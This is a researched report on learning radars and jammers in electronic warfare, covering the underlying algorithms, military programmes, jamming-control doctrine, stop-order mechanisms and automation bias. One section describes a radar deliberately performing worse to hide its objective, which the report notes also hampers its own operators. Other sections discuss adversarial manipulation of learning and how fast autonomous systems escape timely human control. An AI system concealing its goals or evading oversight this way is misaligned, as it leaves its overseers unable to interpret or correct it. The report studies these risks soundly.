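The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so in the last row the opponent model needed about two seconds and the deep Q-network needed 20 minutes. If the gain carried over to real equipment, it could make learning fast enough to be useful within a single encounter.

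The conditions of the comparison favour the new method, however, because the jammer's rule never changes, the software is given the number of past pulses the rule depends on, and the radar can read the jammer's action after every pulse. If the jammer were learning too, the counts would mix its old and new behaviour. The cost function measures only the radar's own signal quality, so the results don't show the effects on anyone else using those frequencies.

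Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, this time measured against the best choice in every round. The limit rises with the number of possible histories. The radar has 81 options for each pulse and the jammer has at least as many, so there are at least 43 million possible two-pulse histories. With that many, the limit exceeds the worst possible regret for roughly the first 750 million pulses, or nearly nine days. The evidence for fast learning therefore comes from the simulations, and the proof adds little support over the length of a mission.

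### Inferring an opponent's aims, and misleading it

Liu and colleagues' radar predicts what a jammer will do next. An observer can also try to infer the other side's goals, which may help it predict reactions to new situations. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from behaviour and estimates the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses a method from economics. A shopper who buys apples when pears are cheaper seems to prefer apples. If she also buys pears when apples are cheaper, no consistent preference explains both purchases. For a radar, the movements of the aircraft it tracks correspond to prices, and its choices of signal correspond to purchases. The observer first tests whether any single objective could explain the radar's choices. If one could, the observer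 calculates the set of objectives that fit and uses it to predict a range of next responses.

The method yields a set of possible objectives because many objectives lead to the same choices, so even a perfect record of those choices cannot single out one. Krishnamurthy also studies sensors that are still learning. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target estimates a radar's reward while the radar tracks it. None of this work shows that anyone can do the same with a real radar, whose signals an observer might receive only in fragments.

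A radar can hide its objective from an observer by deliberately responding slightly worse than it could. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, chose the losses so that the radar's true objective only just fitted its observed behaviour. In their simulations, a small loss of performance largely hid the objective. In the version with noisy observations, pushing concealment to the limit makes the radar give the same response every time, which removes the benefit of adapting. The researchers assume an observer who does not know about the masking, and they leave open what happens when the observer knows and plans for it.

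Masking also makes the radar harder for its own operators to supervise. An operator who sees a poor choice would not know whether the radar was hiding its objective or had learned something wrong, unless the display marked the choices that were deliberately poor.

An opponent can also influence what a system learns. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) discusses interference designed to confuse a radar and force it to change its signal. A radar can also be misled by its own experience. In the earlier Q-learning example, the two-channel radar left channel A after two clear pulses and two jammed ones. If the jammer instead leaves A alone until the channel's value has risen almost to its ceiling of 10, then starts jamming, the radar stays on A for 14 jammed pulses before it moves, with the same settings and no random exploration. The long run of clear pulses would probably also have reassured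 anyone watching the display.

### Can limits on the options restore control?

After a mission, engineers could in principle replay every change in a learning system, given its starting policy, its learning rule, its random numbers and everything it received. Before the mission, designers know the starting policy and the learning rule but not how the enemy will behave, which the enemy has good reason to hide. Nobody can therefore list in advance the policies a system might reach five minutes after an officer authorises it, and the opponent influences which one it reaches. If both sides use such systems, neither government will have chosen the resulting exchange, which could matter in a crisis.

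The exact path that learning takes arguably matters less if designers limit the system's options. In the two-channel game, the radar always uses channel A or B, whatever either side learns. If both channels are harmless and something outside the learned policy enforces the limit, people can approve the system without predicting what the enemy will do. This argument works well for any harm that a single transmission can cause, such as jamming a distress frequency.

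It works less well for harm that builds up over time. One jammer might switch between A and B after every pulse, while another spends ten seconds on each. Both use B half the time, but the ambulance radio might keep working under one and not the other. Even short lists of options produce more sequences than anyone can check. In the game that Li and colleagues simulated, 27 radar options and five jammer options led to about 332 million possible outcomes after four pulses.

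Tighter limits also make a system easier to beat. If a jammer can cover one channel at a time, a radar that chooses at random among ten equally good channels loses 10 per cent of its pulses. With five channels it loses 20 per cent, and with one it loses them all. Designers will therefore be under pressure to keep the list of permitted channels long.

Limits on the system's options still depend less on the opponent than any other part of the design, but they need to cover more than which frequencies it may use. Capping how long the jammer may stay on channel B at a time, and its total time there, would protect the ambulance radio better than simply approving B as a permitted channel. Designers can set both caps before they know anything about the enemy.

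## Which learning systems have militaries built, tested or fielded?

Most of the learning systems described so far have existed only in simulation. Since about 2010, the United States has paid companies to build equipment based on the same ideas, and it has flown a jammer that its maker described as learning. None of the best-documented cases involved a jammer that kept learning in combat, but one may exist, because forces keep secret how their jammers work.

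### Sorting the record

The public record covers four stages: research, demonstration, purchase and operational use. Research appears in papers and early contracts. Companies and agencies usually announce demonstrations themselves, so they choose what to report. Budget requests and contract notices are evidence of a purchase, though Congress may refuse a request and a contract may cover only test equipment. Evidence of operational use comes mostly from the forces involved and from reporters who talk to them.

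Autonomy and learning need separate evidence. A jammer that recognises a radar from its library and starts jamming unaided is autonomous, but it learns nothing. Software that must wait for an officer's approval has little autonomy, even if it has learned a new response. To demonstrate learning, a developer would have to show that experience changed how the system responded to the same situation. A contract that mentions "machine learning" does not establish that the system learns in use, because the term covers frozen models as well as online learning.

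The table gives the furthest stage that the evidence supports for each system. No entry is based on a published test report, which would be the best guide to how well a system works.

| System | Furthest stage | Main evidence | Autonomy | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE, an American jammer for radio links | Flight demonstration | Contractor's announcement and a programme manager's account | Claimed | Claimed, without figures |
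| ARC, American software against unfamiliar radars | Demonstration in a test environment | Contractor's statements | Claimed | Claimed, without figures |
| Upgrade to the US Navy's Growler jamming aircraft | Purchase of test equipment and support | Contract and budget records | Planned | Planned, but perhaps not during flight |
| US Air Force cognitive programme | Budget request | Budget summary | Planned | Planned, kind unclear |
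| L3Harris and Shield AI drones | Flight demonstration | Companies' announcement | Claimed | Not claimed |
| Jamming in Ukraine | Operational use | Press reports | Unclear | Use of AI reported, kind unclear |
| Chinese studies of learning radars | Research | Papers | In simulation | In simulation |

### BLADE, against radio links

In 2010 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids for a jammer that could learn, for use against radio links that change their behaviour. It called the programme Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE).

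According to *BLADE*, DARPA's summary page for the programme, the software had to detect and characterise a new radio threat, build a countermeasure, and judge the damage from changes it could observe over the air. Many simulations avoid the third task by giving the jammer data on its victim's true performance.

Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories led the team. GovConWire reported that the first-phase contract was worth $5.9 million over 15 months. By March 2014 DARPA intended to give Lockheed the third phase without a competition. Raytheon's specialists would help test the software in the field, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to field-test artificial intelligence to counter adaptive electronic warfare* (2014).

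Lockheed announced the results of the airborne tests in June 2016. The programme had finished with a demonstration flight in February, apparently of the same year, according to Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries*, which drew on information from Paul Tilghman, the manager of both DARPA programmes. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that the learning software ran on Raytheon's Silencer, an electronic warfare system, aboard a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft. The team collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. Lockheed said that the system sensed, characterised and jammed adaptive communications.

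This is fair evidence that learning software ran on real hardware in the air and dealt with real signals, but poor evidence of how well it worked. The public accounts do not give the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, or how often the software's assessment of its own success was wrong. They also leave open whether a person approved each countermeasure and whether the jamming affected anyone else. Effects on others matter here because the aircraft was picking up mobile phones, which civilians also use.

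Lockheed's best-known claim is that BLADE could detect, characterise and counter advanced radio threats in "minutes, not months". The phrase comes from the company's announcement, reproduced in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). No public measurements support the claim.

Software that builds a countermeasure in minutes replaces the months that specialists spend writing a library file, but not the testing. Testing takes at least as long as the writing, according to estimates that Vedula and colleagues gathered, and is still needed unless the first use against a real target counts as the test. The software would also save much less time in an emergency, when programmers may need only days to write a file.

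If true, though, the claim is mildly encouraging for human control. If a new countermeasure takes minutes to build, an officer has time to look at it before the jammer first uses it, even if nobody could follow its later adjustments.

### ARC, against unfamiliar radars

DARPA's second programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), took on a harder opponent, since a radar sends no acknowledgements for a jammer to overhear. DARPA wanted aircraft to generate countermeasures, in real time, to radars that were new, unknown or able to adapt. It set out four functions:

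- picking an unknown radar's signal out from hostile, friendly and neutral ones;
- deducing what threat the radar posed;
- building and transmitting a signal to produce a chosen effect on it;
- judging from the radar's visible behaviour whether the signal had worked.

The first function affects the safety of bystanders, because a system that cannot tell a neutral signal from a hostile one might build an effective countermeasure to the wrong transmitter. The second goes beyond the simulations, where the experimenters had already decided who the enemy was. If software makes that deduction in flight, it takes over part of a judgment that analysts used to make in a laboratory.

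DARPA also wanted the software to fit existing jammers without much change to their radio hardware. This would save money but make the spread of learning jammers harder to track. A jammer that learns could look the same from outside as one that uses a written library, and a software update could turn one into the other.

The defence company BAE Systems won $13.3 million for the third phase, bringing its total from the programme to $35.5 million, according to Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. The plan was to finish the algorithms, test their readiness, and prepare to move the technology to aircraft such as the newest stealth fighters. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* names machine learning as one of the techniques, alongside signal processing and "intelligent algorithms". That description doesn't show how much the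 system relied on machine learning.

The strongest public result comes from the second phase. Louis Trebaol, who managed ARC at BAE Systems, said in Critical Comms' *BAE Systems receives ARC project contract* that the team had characterised and countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment". There, the simulated threat normally reacts to the jamming and the jammer receives the reaction. This is more demanding than playing back a recording, which does not respond to the jammer, but the people who built the test also decided how the threat would react.

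Trebaol said the next step was to test against the most advanced radars in the American inventory. Engineers could inspect these real radars to learn whether the jamming had worked, which they could not do with an enemy's. The public account of ARC ends with that plan. It includes no flight result comparable even to Lockheed's short account of BLADE, and no figures on how often the software correctly judged whether its jamming had worked.

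### The doubts of 2016

Six months after Lockheed's announcement, Werner Dahm, chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, still called cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail". The board, which gives the service independent scientific advice, had studied how to respond to uncertain or adaptive threats in 2016, and Dahm presented the year's work at the Pentagon that December. C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare?* (2016) reports his remarks.

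Dahm reserved the word "cognitive" for a system that could enter an area knowing nothing about the enemy's equipment, come to understand it, and quickly devise countermeasures. It would provoke the enemy system, observe the response, and try a few signals until it found one that worked. A merely adaptive system could operate in the same area but could not reach that understanding quickly. He thought fairly simple adaptive systems would bring surprisingly large benefits and that the Air Force could realistically build them.

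Dahm's remarks are compatible with Lockheed's. The company reported a trial against radio links, while Dahm was judging what the Air Force could count on against unfamiliar systems of all kinds. But his remarks suggest that a successful flight had not persuaded an informed outsider that the problem was solved. He also said the distinction was not one of the study's main findings, so his comment is weaker evidence than a formal conclusion would be.

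The comment is also ten years old, and machine learning has improved so much since then that the comment is a poor guide to what engineers could build now. His distinction remains useful because manufacturers still use "cognitive" and "adaptive" loosely. His description also shows that this kind of learning requires the system to provoke a real opponent, which a commander would want to know before switching it on.

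### The Navy's Growler

The clearest American attempt to move machine learning into a combat jammer is Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM), part of an upgrade to the EA-18G Growler, a carrier-based jet the Navy has had since 2009. Like ARC, REAM aims to counter unknown radars, but its documented development went through the Navy's own research office rather than DARPA.

*Northrop Grumman wins contract for REAM program* (LaPorta, 2018) reported that in April 2018 the Navy awarded the company a contract worth more than $7.2 million to develop machine learning algorithms for REAM. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* for fiscal year 2020 then added money to move the technology from the Office of Naval Research to the aircraft.

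In March 2026 the Navy placed a $60.1 million order with Boeing for the phase of the upgrade that includes REAM. *Boeing Contracted for Beowulf MFA Development and Integration* (Scott, 2026) reports that the order covers test support, installation in test aircraft, and checks that the equipment works as intended, but it does not include systems for the fleet. The work runs up to February 2029, so testing should end nearly eleven years after the 2018 contract. Janes, citing the Naval Air Systems Command, describes the upgraded Growler as still in development.

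Scott reports that REAM uses advanced machine learning against "agile, adaptive, and unknown hostile radars or radar modes". This is strong evidence that the Navy wants machine learning in the aircraft, but it does not establish that the software will learn in flight, because a frozen model could also respond to a radar it had not been trained on.

How control will be divided between crew and software is equally unclear. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026) expects the algorithms to improve the aircraft's real-time decision aids, which give the crew recommendations, and to increase its autonomous responses, which do not wait for the crew. As the Navy gains confidence, the upgrade could shift from recommendations towards autonomous responses with little visible change to the aircraft.

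Spending on Growler upgrades is not necessarily investment in learning. The Navy also gave Boeing a $34 million contract for Beowulf, a later phase of the same upgrade, and Scott reports that the value could rise to $489.3 million. Beowulf adds an advanced antenna array to support the Growler's receiver, but better reception would help any jammer, whether it learns or uses a library. Funding for the Next Generation Jammer, the pods that will replace the Growler's old ones, is not evidence of learning either. The Navy asked for $497 million for them in fiscal year 2027, up from $215 million the year before, according to GovConWire.

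### The Air Force's new budget line

The Air Force's publicly known work is less advanced. In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the service requested $44.3 million for a programme called Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare, which HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare* summarises from budget documents. The programme aims to use AI and machine learning to analyse how opponents use the spectrum, help make decisions in real time, and carry out electronic attack.

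The money goes to several efforts, the largest of which is an "application pipeline", a common software base that can run many electronic attack programs and move new ones quickly from the laboratory to equipment in service. Another would repackage jammers now built into aircraft as smaller units that uncrewed aircraft could also carry. A third, an analysis of alternatives, compares possible approaches, including different algorithms and simulation tools.

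The Air Force doesn't expect the work to become a programme of record, with a settled requirement and a regular place in the budget, until fiscal year 2028. It is still comparing approaches, so it has probably not decided how much its jammers should learn while in use.

The effort is older than its budget line, which shows no spending before 2026. The Air Force previously paid for cognitive electronic warfare under a broader programme and then moved it, according to HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Development*. Congress also added money in fiscal year 2024 for electronic warfare systems that use AI.

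For comparison, the Air Force asked for $60.1 million in the same 2026 request to repair and modernise the reprogramming system that keeps its threat libraries up to date, according to HigherGov's *Electromagnetic Warfare Int Reprog (EWIR)*. The sum happens to match the Navy's order. Some of the money is for new spectrum technology, so the two budget lines overlap in purpose. Still, the service evidently doesn't expect learning to make its libraries unnecessary soon.

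Both sums are small beside the cost of aircraft. For fiscal year 2027 the Air Force requested $660 million for three more EA-37Bs, its new jamming jets, or $220 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Nearly Double EA-37 Electronic Attack Fleet*. The whole cognitive request for 2026 was about a fifth of the price of one jet. The EA-37B had just completed its first combat deployment, which counts as operational use but does not show that the jammer learns.

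One stated goal of the Air Force programme is to share attack techniques and targeting criteria across all the American forces. With a library, specialists check a response before they distribute it. If a jammer generated its own response and the network passed it on, one system's mistake could reach many others. The budget summary does not make clear who would approve a technique before it spread.

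### The drone flights of 2026

The most widely reported recent demonstration showed autonomy but gave no evidence of learning. The American defence company L3Harris makes DiSCO, a network that gathers information about the spectrum from many units. Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies uncrewed aircraft and makes decisions during a mission. The companies first tested the two together in simulation in February 2026. L3Harris (2026) announced the test in March and said a live flight with real transmitters would follow.

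A separate trial took place in between, during a US Army experiment. L3Harris (2026) said in April that several drones carrying its Deceptor jammer had located transmitters, combined data from multiple sensors and jammed the transmitters. The company called the capability autonomous and the sensing and jamming "AI-enabled". It also mentioned reducing the burden on operators, which suggests that they still had some part in the work. The announcement does not make clear whether an operator approved the jamming.

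The live flight with Hivemind followed, which L3Harris (2026) announced on 16 July. Drones on a test range sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the information through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on an L3Harris drone called Green Wolf, then sent the following drones through a safe zone. The companies say that no person intervened.

If that account is accurate, the software made and carried out a decision by itself in flight. But the only response the account describes in any detail is a change of route. Although Green Wolf carried electronic attack equipment, L3Harris did not say that it jammed anything on this flight. Rerouting is also less risky to others than jamming, because a drone that flies around a transmitter does not interfere with anyone's signals.

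None of this requires learning, either. To avoid an unknown transmitter, software needs an estimate of the transmitter's position and a rule about how far away to stay. Engineers could write that rule in advance, and it would work the same way on every flight. Machine learning may have helped to characterise the signals, but the companies did not claim that anything changed with experience.

Some coverage claimed more than the companies did. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* ("Drones have begun to make decisions without a human", 2026) reported that the drones detect and "neutralise" threats without human involvement. L3Harris had used "neutralize" in April about the Army experiment, where the drones did jam. In July, writing about the other event, it said that the drones "responded". A reader who combined the two events would conclude that the drones decide to jam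 entirely by themselves, which neither announcement clearly describes.

L3Harris designed Deceptor for use on thousands of uncrewed vehicles. Even at that scale, autonomous drones that follow the same written rule can share one set of tests. If each drone instead learned from its own flights, each would have a different policy to test.

### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence of jamming in use, and it shows how much people can adapt without a learning machine. In early 2024 Russian engineers modified the satellite navigation receivers on the air force's glide bombs to make them harder to jam. Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare team, responded by changing its jammers, according to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. Each side observed the other, found a weakness and redesigned its equipment.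 A learning jammer goes through the same cycle, but here engineers did the learning and could explain what they had changed.

*The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare*, a Wall Street Journal report (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026), describes the same team. Two Russian ballistic missiles aimed at a government site in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro River, and Night Watch says its Lima system brought them down, though the credit rests on the unit's own claim. Around that time, navigation apps on many phones in the city placed their users in Peru, which shows how widely such a signal can reach. Misleading civilian phones may be acceptable if it stops a missile, but somebody has to weigh the two, and a system rewarded only for stopping missiles would ignore the effect on phones.

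MacDonald and Nikolaienko also report that both sides are jumping between frequencies, to jam each other and to avoid being jammed, and are "increasingly using AI to do that". This evidence from an active war makes it quite likely that some machine learning is in use at the front. But the phrase could mean that a frozen model identifies signals for an operator who then picks the frequency, that a model picks the frequency itself, or, in the most demanding case, that software keeps changing its own policy as the enemy responds.

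If a drone changes frequency when it loses its link, an observer can't tell from this behavior alone whether the system learned it. Engineers can write that rule in a few lines, and from the ground it would look much like a learned choice. The software's update history would be better evidence. If engineers install a new version every week, the system is probably learning between missions, if at all, and they have a chance to check each version. They don't have that chance if the stored values change during a flight.

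The report also describes how the United States used electronic warfare at the start of the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, cutting off the Venezuelans' ability to see and communicate. Like the EA-37B's deployment, this shows that jamming has become a normal way to begin an operation, but it does not show how the jammers chose their signals.

### Chinese research

Chinese researchers have written some of the most relevant open work on learning radars, including Li and colleagues' game of four pulses and Liu and colleagues' radar that predicts a jammer's reactions. Both ran only in simulation, so they are at the research stage.

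Such papers show that people in China understand the problem and have methods that might solve parts of it, but not that the People's Liberation Army has a radar that uses those methods. Likewise, American research such as Schutz and colleagues' simulated jammer is no evidence that the US military has bought a similar system. A lack of papers would not show that a military has no such system, because a laboratory whose work is close to military use has good reason to stop publishing.

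A tender for a named system or a record of trials with real equipment would be stronger evidence. Recordings of a radar changing its response to the same jamming during an encounter would also be stronger evidence, but they would be hard to interpret because a software-defined radar with several prepared signals and a prewritten rule for switching between them could repeatedly surprise an opponent without learning anything.

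## Where can a person control a system that acts faster than people can?

Suppose, for illustration, that a jammer acts once every 10 milliseconds and its operator needs one second to notice a mistake and react. The jammer would act 100 times before the operator's veto took effect.

One second is also optimistic, because it assumes the operator is watching the display and the mistake is visible there. If the operator takes 30 seconds to realise something is wrong, the jammer acts 3,000 times before then. Requiring approval for each action would prevent this, but it would slow the jammer from 100 actions a second to one.

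The number of actions is a poor guide to the harm, though. A hundred transmissions on a frequency that only the enemy uses may affect nobody else, while a hundred on a distress frequency could block a second of a call for help. People's influence over what a jammer can do in that second is greatest before the mission starts. During the mission they can cut a mistake short, and afterwards they can stop the jammer from repeating it.

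### Before the mission

Before a mission, people can set the jammer's goal, its reward, the area, the duration, the maximum power and the forbidden frequencies. Most of these limits are older than learning jammers. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine lets staff restrict where and when a unit transmits, and the frequencies, power and form of signal it uses. Units ask a spectrum cell at headquarters for permission to transmit, the cell combines the requests into one plan, and the joint force commander approves the plan.

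These limits apply whatever the jammer learns, but they also slow it down. Requests that arrive after the planning deadline go through a shortened staff review, so a jammer that finds a better frequency outside its allotment would have to wait for staff approval before using it.

Some limits are firmer than others. A duration limit is simple to enforce. At 100 actions a second, a 30-minute authorisation allows at most 180,000 actions. An area limit is looser, because an aircraft's transmissions can reach beyond the area it is confined to. Confining the aircraft limits the effects on the ground only if somebody also limits its transmission power and direction. Forbidden frequencies need a filter outside the learned policy, because a penalty in the reward discourages their use but does not prevent it.

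Online learning adds decisions that a jammer with a written library never required. Somebody has to decide whether the stored values may change in flight, how often the jammer may try random options, and how far its behaviour may depart from the tested version before it must stop or get approval. An officer might allow random trials only on frequencies where a mistake would affect nobody else.

### Who may authorise electronic attack?

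The current American doctrine dates from May 2020, when it replaced an older manual on electronic warfare. It broadened what used to be "jamming control authority" into "electromagnetic attack control authority", which is a commander's authority to order forces to start or stop transmitting. The joint force commander should pass this authority down to the lowest level that meets three conditions:

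- the people there know what is happening in the spectrum around them;
- they have "positive control" of the jammer;
- they can monitor and assess its transmissions well enough to decide on corrections.

The crew of an aircraft with an ordinary jammer could plausibly meet all three. With a learning jammer, monitoring and assessment become much harder, because the transmissions change too fast to follow and the jammer can only infer whether they worked. The jammer's speed is a reason to place the authority closer to it. But if the crew cannot assess the transmissions, the doctrine's wording suggests that the authority should stay at a higher level, where people may have better information, although they will take longer to act.

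A separate spectrum coordinating authority, usually the operations staff, sets priorities and issues the restricted frequency list. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it does not track and direct individual transmissions, so headquarters may not be watching each jammer.

### The restricted frequency list

The restricted frequency list contains the frequencies that friendly forces must not jam, or may jam only under certain conditions. The spectrum cell compiles it from what the operations, intelligence and communications staffs submit, and updates it during the operation. The table shows the list's three kinds of entry. The definitions come from the doctrine, and the last column is an inference from them.

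| Entry | What it covers | What software needs to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Friendly frequencies too important for friendly forces ever to jam deliberately, including international distress and safety frequencies | The list |
| Protected | Friendly frequencies in use for a particular operation, for a limited period | The list, a clock and prompt updates |
| Guarded | Enemy frequencies that friendly forces are listening to, or that they jam after a commander has weighed the gain against the lost intelligence | A commander's decision |

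Guarded frequencies are the hardest for a learning jammer to handle. A busy enemy frequency may be worth listening to, but the jammer will probably earn a high reward for disrupting it. Unless designers find a way to penalize the loss of intelligence, the jammer has no incentive to leave the frequency alone. A filter can keep the jammer off the frequency until a commander decides whether to jam it, but that decision has to come from the commander.

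Planners keep the list to the minimum that friendly forces need to achieve their objectives, so it may omit frequencies that are unsafe to jam, such as those used by a hospital's wireless network. Doctrine covers some civilian effects separately; for example, planners are supposed to analyse how interference with satellite navigation would affect civilian users and infrastructure. A learning jammer could still choose a frequency that nobody had analysed, so it is safer to give it a list of permitted frequencies as well as forbidden ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already describe a suitable tool, the allotment plan, which reserves bands for a particular organisation or function.

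Only the spectrum coordinating authority can order the removal of a restriction, after it or its delegate judges that the attack is worth more than the information at stake. The one broad exception is the self-protection of friendly forces, which "has priority over all controls". Taken literally, this exception covers even taboo frequencies, although their definition rules out deliberate jamming.

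The exception is easy to defend when a missile is approaching an aircraft, but software may decide whether the signal comes from a missile's radar. If it mistakes an unfamiliar civilian radar for a threat, that one error makes the radar a target and lifts the restriction that might have protected it. Commanders could reduce this risk by requiring a separate missile-warning sensor to also detect a missile before the jammer may override the list.

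### How does a stop order reach the jammer?

The first person to notice a mistake may be a radio operator in another unit whose link has gone dead. Under the doctrine, users report interference, and their own part of the force tries to resolve it. If that fails, the joint spectrum cell helps, and intelligence staff can help identify the source. Whoever holds attack control authority over the jammer can then order the jamming to stop.

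Suppose the report takes two minutes, finding the source takes three, and passing on the order takes one. The example jammer would act 36,000 times in those six minutes, and the operator's one-second reaction would add only 100 more.

Better information could shorten the search. In April 2025 the Pentagon's information systems agency announced Electromagnetic Battle Management – Joint Decision Support, a tool it had launched with US Strategic Command. DISA (2025) says the tool is meant to improve management of the spectrum. Such a tool could help staff find the jammer responsible, but only if it receives the jammer's actual transmissions. The approved plan would not be enough, because a learning jammer may have changed what it transmits since take-off.

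Jamming can also prevent people from reporting it, or block the order to stop. The enemy might jam the link that carries that order, or the jammer might drown out its own receiver. On a crewed aircraft, somebody on board can still switch the jammer off. For a drone, designers have to decide beforehand what it will do when it loses contact.

If a system goes silent when it loses its control link, bystanders are safer, but an enemy can switch it off by jamming the link. If it carries on, it remains useful against the enemy, but nobody can stop it. It could also fall back on a written library or a frozen model with tighter limits, which would keep some of its usefulness and prevent further learning.

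A renewable authorisation is another compromise. Suppose the drone may transmit for only 60 seconds after it last received a valid renewal, and its control station sends a renewal every 10 seconds. To stop the drone, the station sends a stop order and withholds further renewals. Even if the order never arrives, the drone stops transmitting within 60 seconds, after at most 6,000 more actions.

A short interruption would not silence the drone, because six renewals in a row would have to fail. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through, all six would fail about 1.6 per cent of the time. Under real jamming, the failures are unlikely to be independent, because an enemy who can block one renewal can probably block the next. A determined enemy could still silence the drone after a minute. The commander has to choose how long the authorisation lasts, and might accept a longer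 period far out at sea than near a city.

Two precautions would help in either place. Staff can put the control link's frequency on the restricted list, and designers can make the jammer pause regularly to listen for orders. It has to listen at times anyway to detect whether its target is still transmitting.

### After the mission

At 100 actions a second, a two-hour mission produces 720,000 log entries, more than anyone will read. Reviewers can look for transmissions that the filter blocked, moments when the learned values changed sharply, and times when friendly units reported interference. The log also has to record which version of the learned policy produced each action, or engineers may be unable to reconstruct how the action was chosen.

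The reviewers can then discard the changes by reloading the version used at takeoff, or keep the new version for the next flight. They can also treat what the jammer learned as a suggestion, train another version on the ground from its recordings, and freeze and test that version before anyone flies with it.

The existing procedure for updating threat libraries is a useful model. When somebody reports a change in a radar's signal, analysts check that the sensor did not cause it. They then decide whether the radar has a new capability or is probably malfunctioning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this validation the most important step in the first phase of an update. Specialists choose a response only after that, and then check it in simulations, on a laboratory bench or on a test range.

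A jammer that learns in flight may act on a change before anyone has validated it. It also affects the evidence it collects, because a radar may change its behaviour in response to the jamming. Reviewers therefore need to find out whether the jammer learned something about the enemy, or adapted to a faulty receiver or a coincidence. Recordings from another aircraft would help them tell these possibilities apart.

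People might have to complete this kind of review between flights. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reports that Colonel Koslov once called a three-hour library update a "moonshot". Reviewing a learned policy could take longer because nobody wrote the rule it follows. If the review is slow, the next crew may face the same radar without a response that would have worked.

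### Can full autonomy be acceptable?

Paul Tilghman, who managed the BLADE and ARC programmes at DARPA, argues in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that jamming is a good field in which to develop AI because nobody is asking it to control a lethal system. He thinks that a bad decision does little harm, since the system can correct it almost immediately, and that the risks of the alternative are very high. He concludes that electronic warfare systems can have autonomy "within the right constrained profile".

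This is persuasive for many small errors. If a jammer picks the wrong channel for 10 milliseconds, sees no effect and moves on, nobody may notice. Unlike a bombed building, a jammed radio usually works again once the attack stops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also count low collateral damage among the advantages of electronic attack.

A system can correct an error only if it detects it, and a jammer that scores a mistake as a success will repeat it. Some consequences also last after the jamming stops. The signal itself may be harmless to people, but the loss of a radio or radar can get them killed. For example, if jamming blocks a warning of an incoming missile, restoring the radio a minute later may be too late.

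Tilghman's argument therefore depends heavily on the "constrained profile". His case is strong if people have ruled out the dangerous options and limited how long any mistake can last, but fast correction is a weak defence if the limits still allow the jammer to cut a friendly warning link.

BAE Systems, which developed ARC, describes its technology as supervised. On an undated product page, the company classifies "autonomy-enabled" electronic warfare as "human on the loop" and says such systems are not autonomous weapons. Whether they are autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 is a separate question. The company also says there that once a person activates such a system, it can sense its surroundings, decide on a solution and act "without hands-on input from human operators".

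Both descriptions can be true if the operator can see what the system is doing and stop it in time. The page gives no reaction times or description of what the operator sees. It mentions "pre-specified capabilities", which suggests that people choose the system's options beforehand. Because the page is marketing, it is weak evidence about any particular product. The company's supervised system and Tilghman's autonomous one might even be the same jammer, whose operator has a stop button but little chance to use it well.

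Karen Haigh, co-author of the textbook *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (2021), argues that militaries already trust algorithms in the field. Threat libraries support her point and make it hard to argue that a machine must never start jamming by itself. However, people wrote and tested the responses in those libraries, so there is less reason to trust a jammer that has changed since its last test.

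Commander Michael Posey, a US Navy officer who teaches at the Army War College, argues in the opinion article *Speak Over the Noise* (2023) that people must learn to trust and rely on machine learning, even in combat. He accepts that AI can fail unexpectedly and that people can come to rely on it too much, but he sees this as a reason to start using it now, so that operators and engineers can find and fix the flaws. Citing David Mindell's work, he adds that automation changes people's work without removing them from the decision cycle.

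This is a good argument for training with the equipment, but Posey also expects the spectrum in a major war to be far too complex for a person to understand during a mission. If he is right, a supervisor will often be unable to tell whether the jammer is choosing well.

### When supervision is only nominal

Psychologists have for decades studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. On a monitoring task, these participants did worse than those who had no aid. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

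Both errors could easily occur with a jammer. An operator might overlook interference with a friendly radio because no alert appeared, or extend the jamming because the display showed success. The participants were students in a simple simulator, so the size of the effect might be different for trained crews, but expertise is unlikely to remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

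Weak supervision can also put the blame in the wrong place. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A jammer operator who had a stop button but a misleading display would be in that position.

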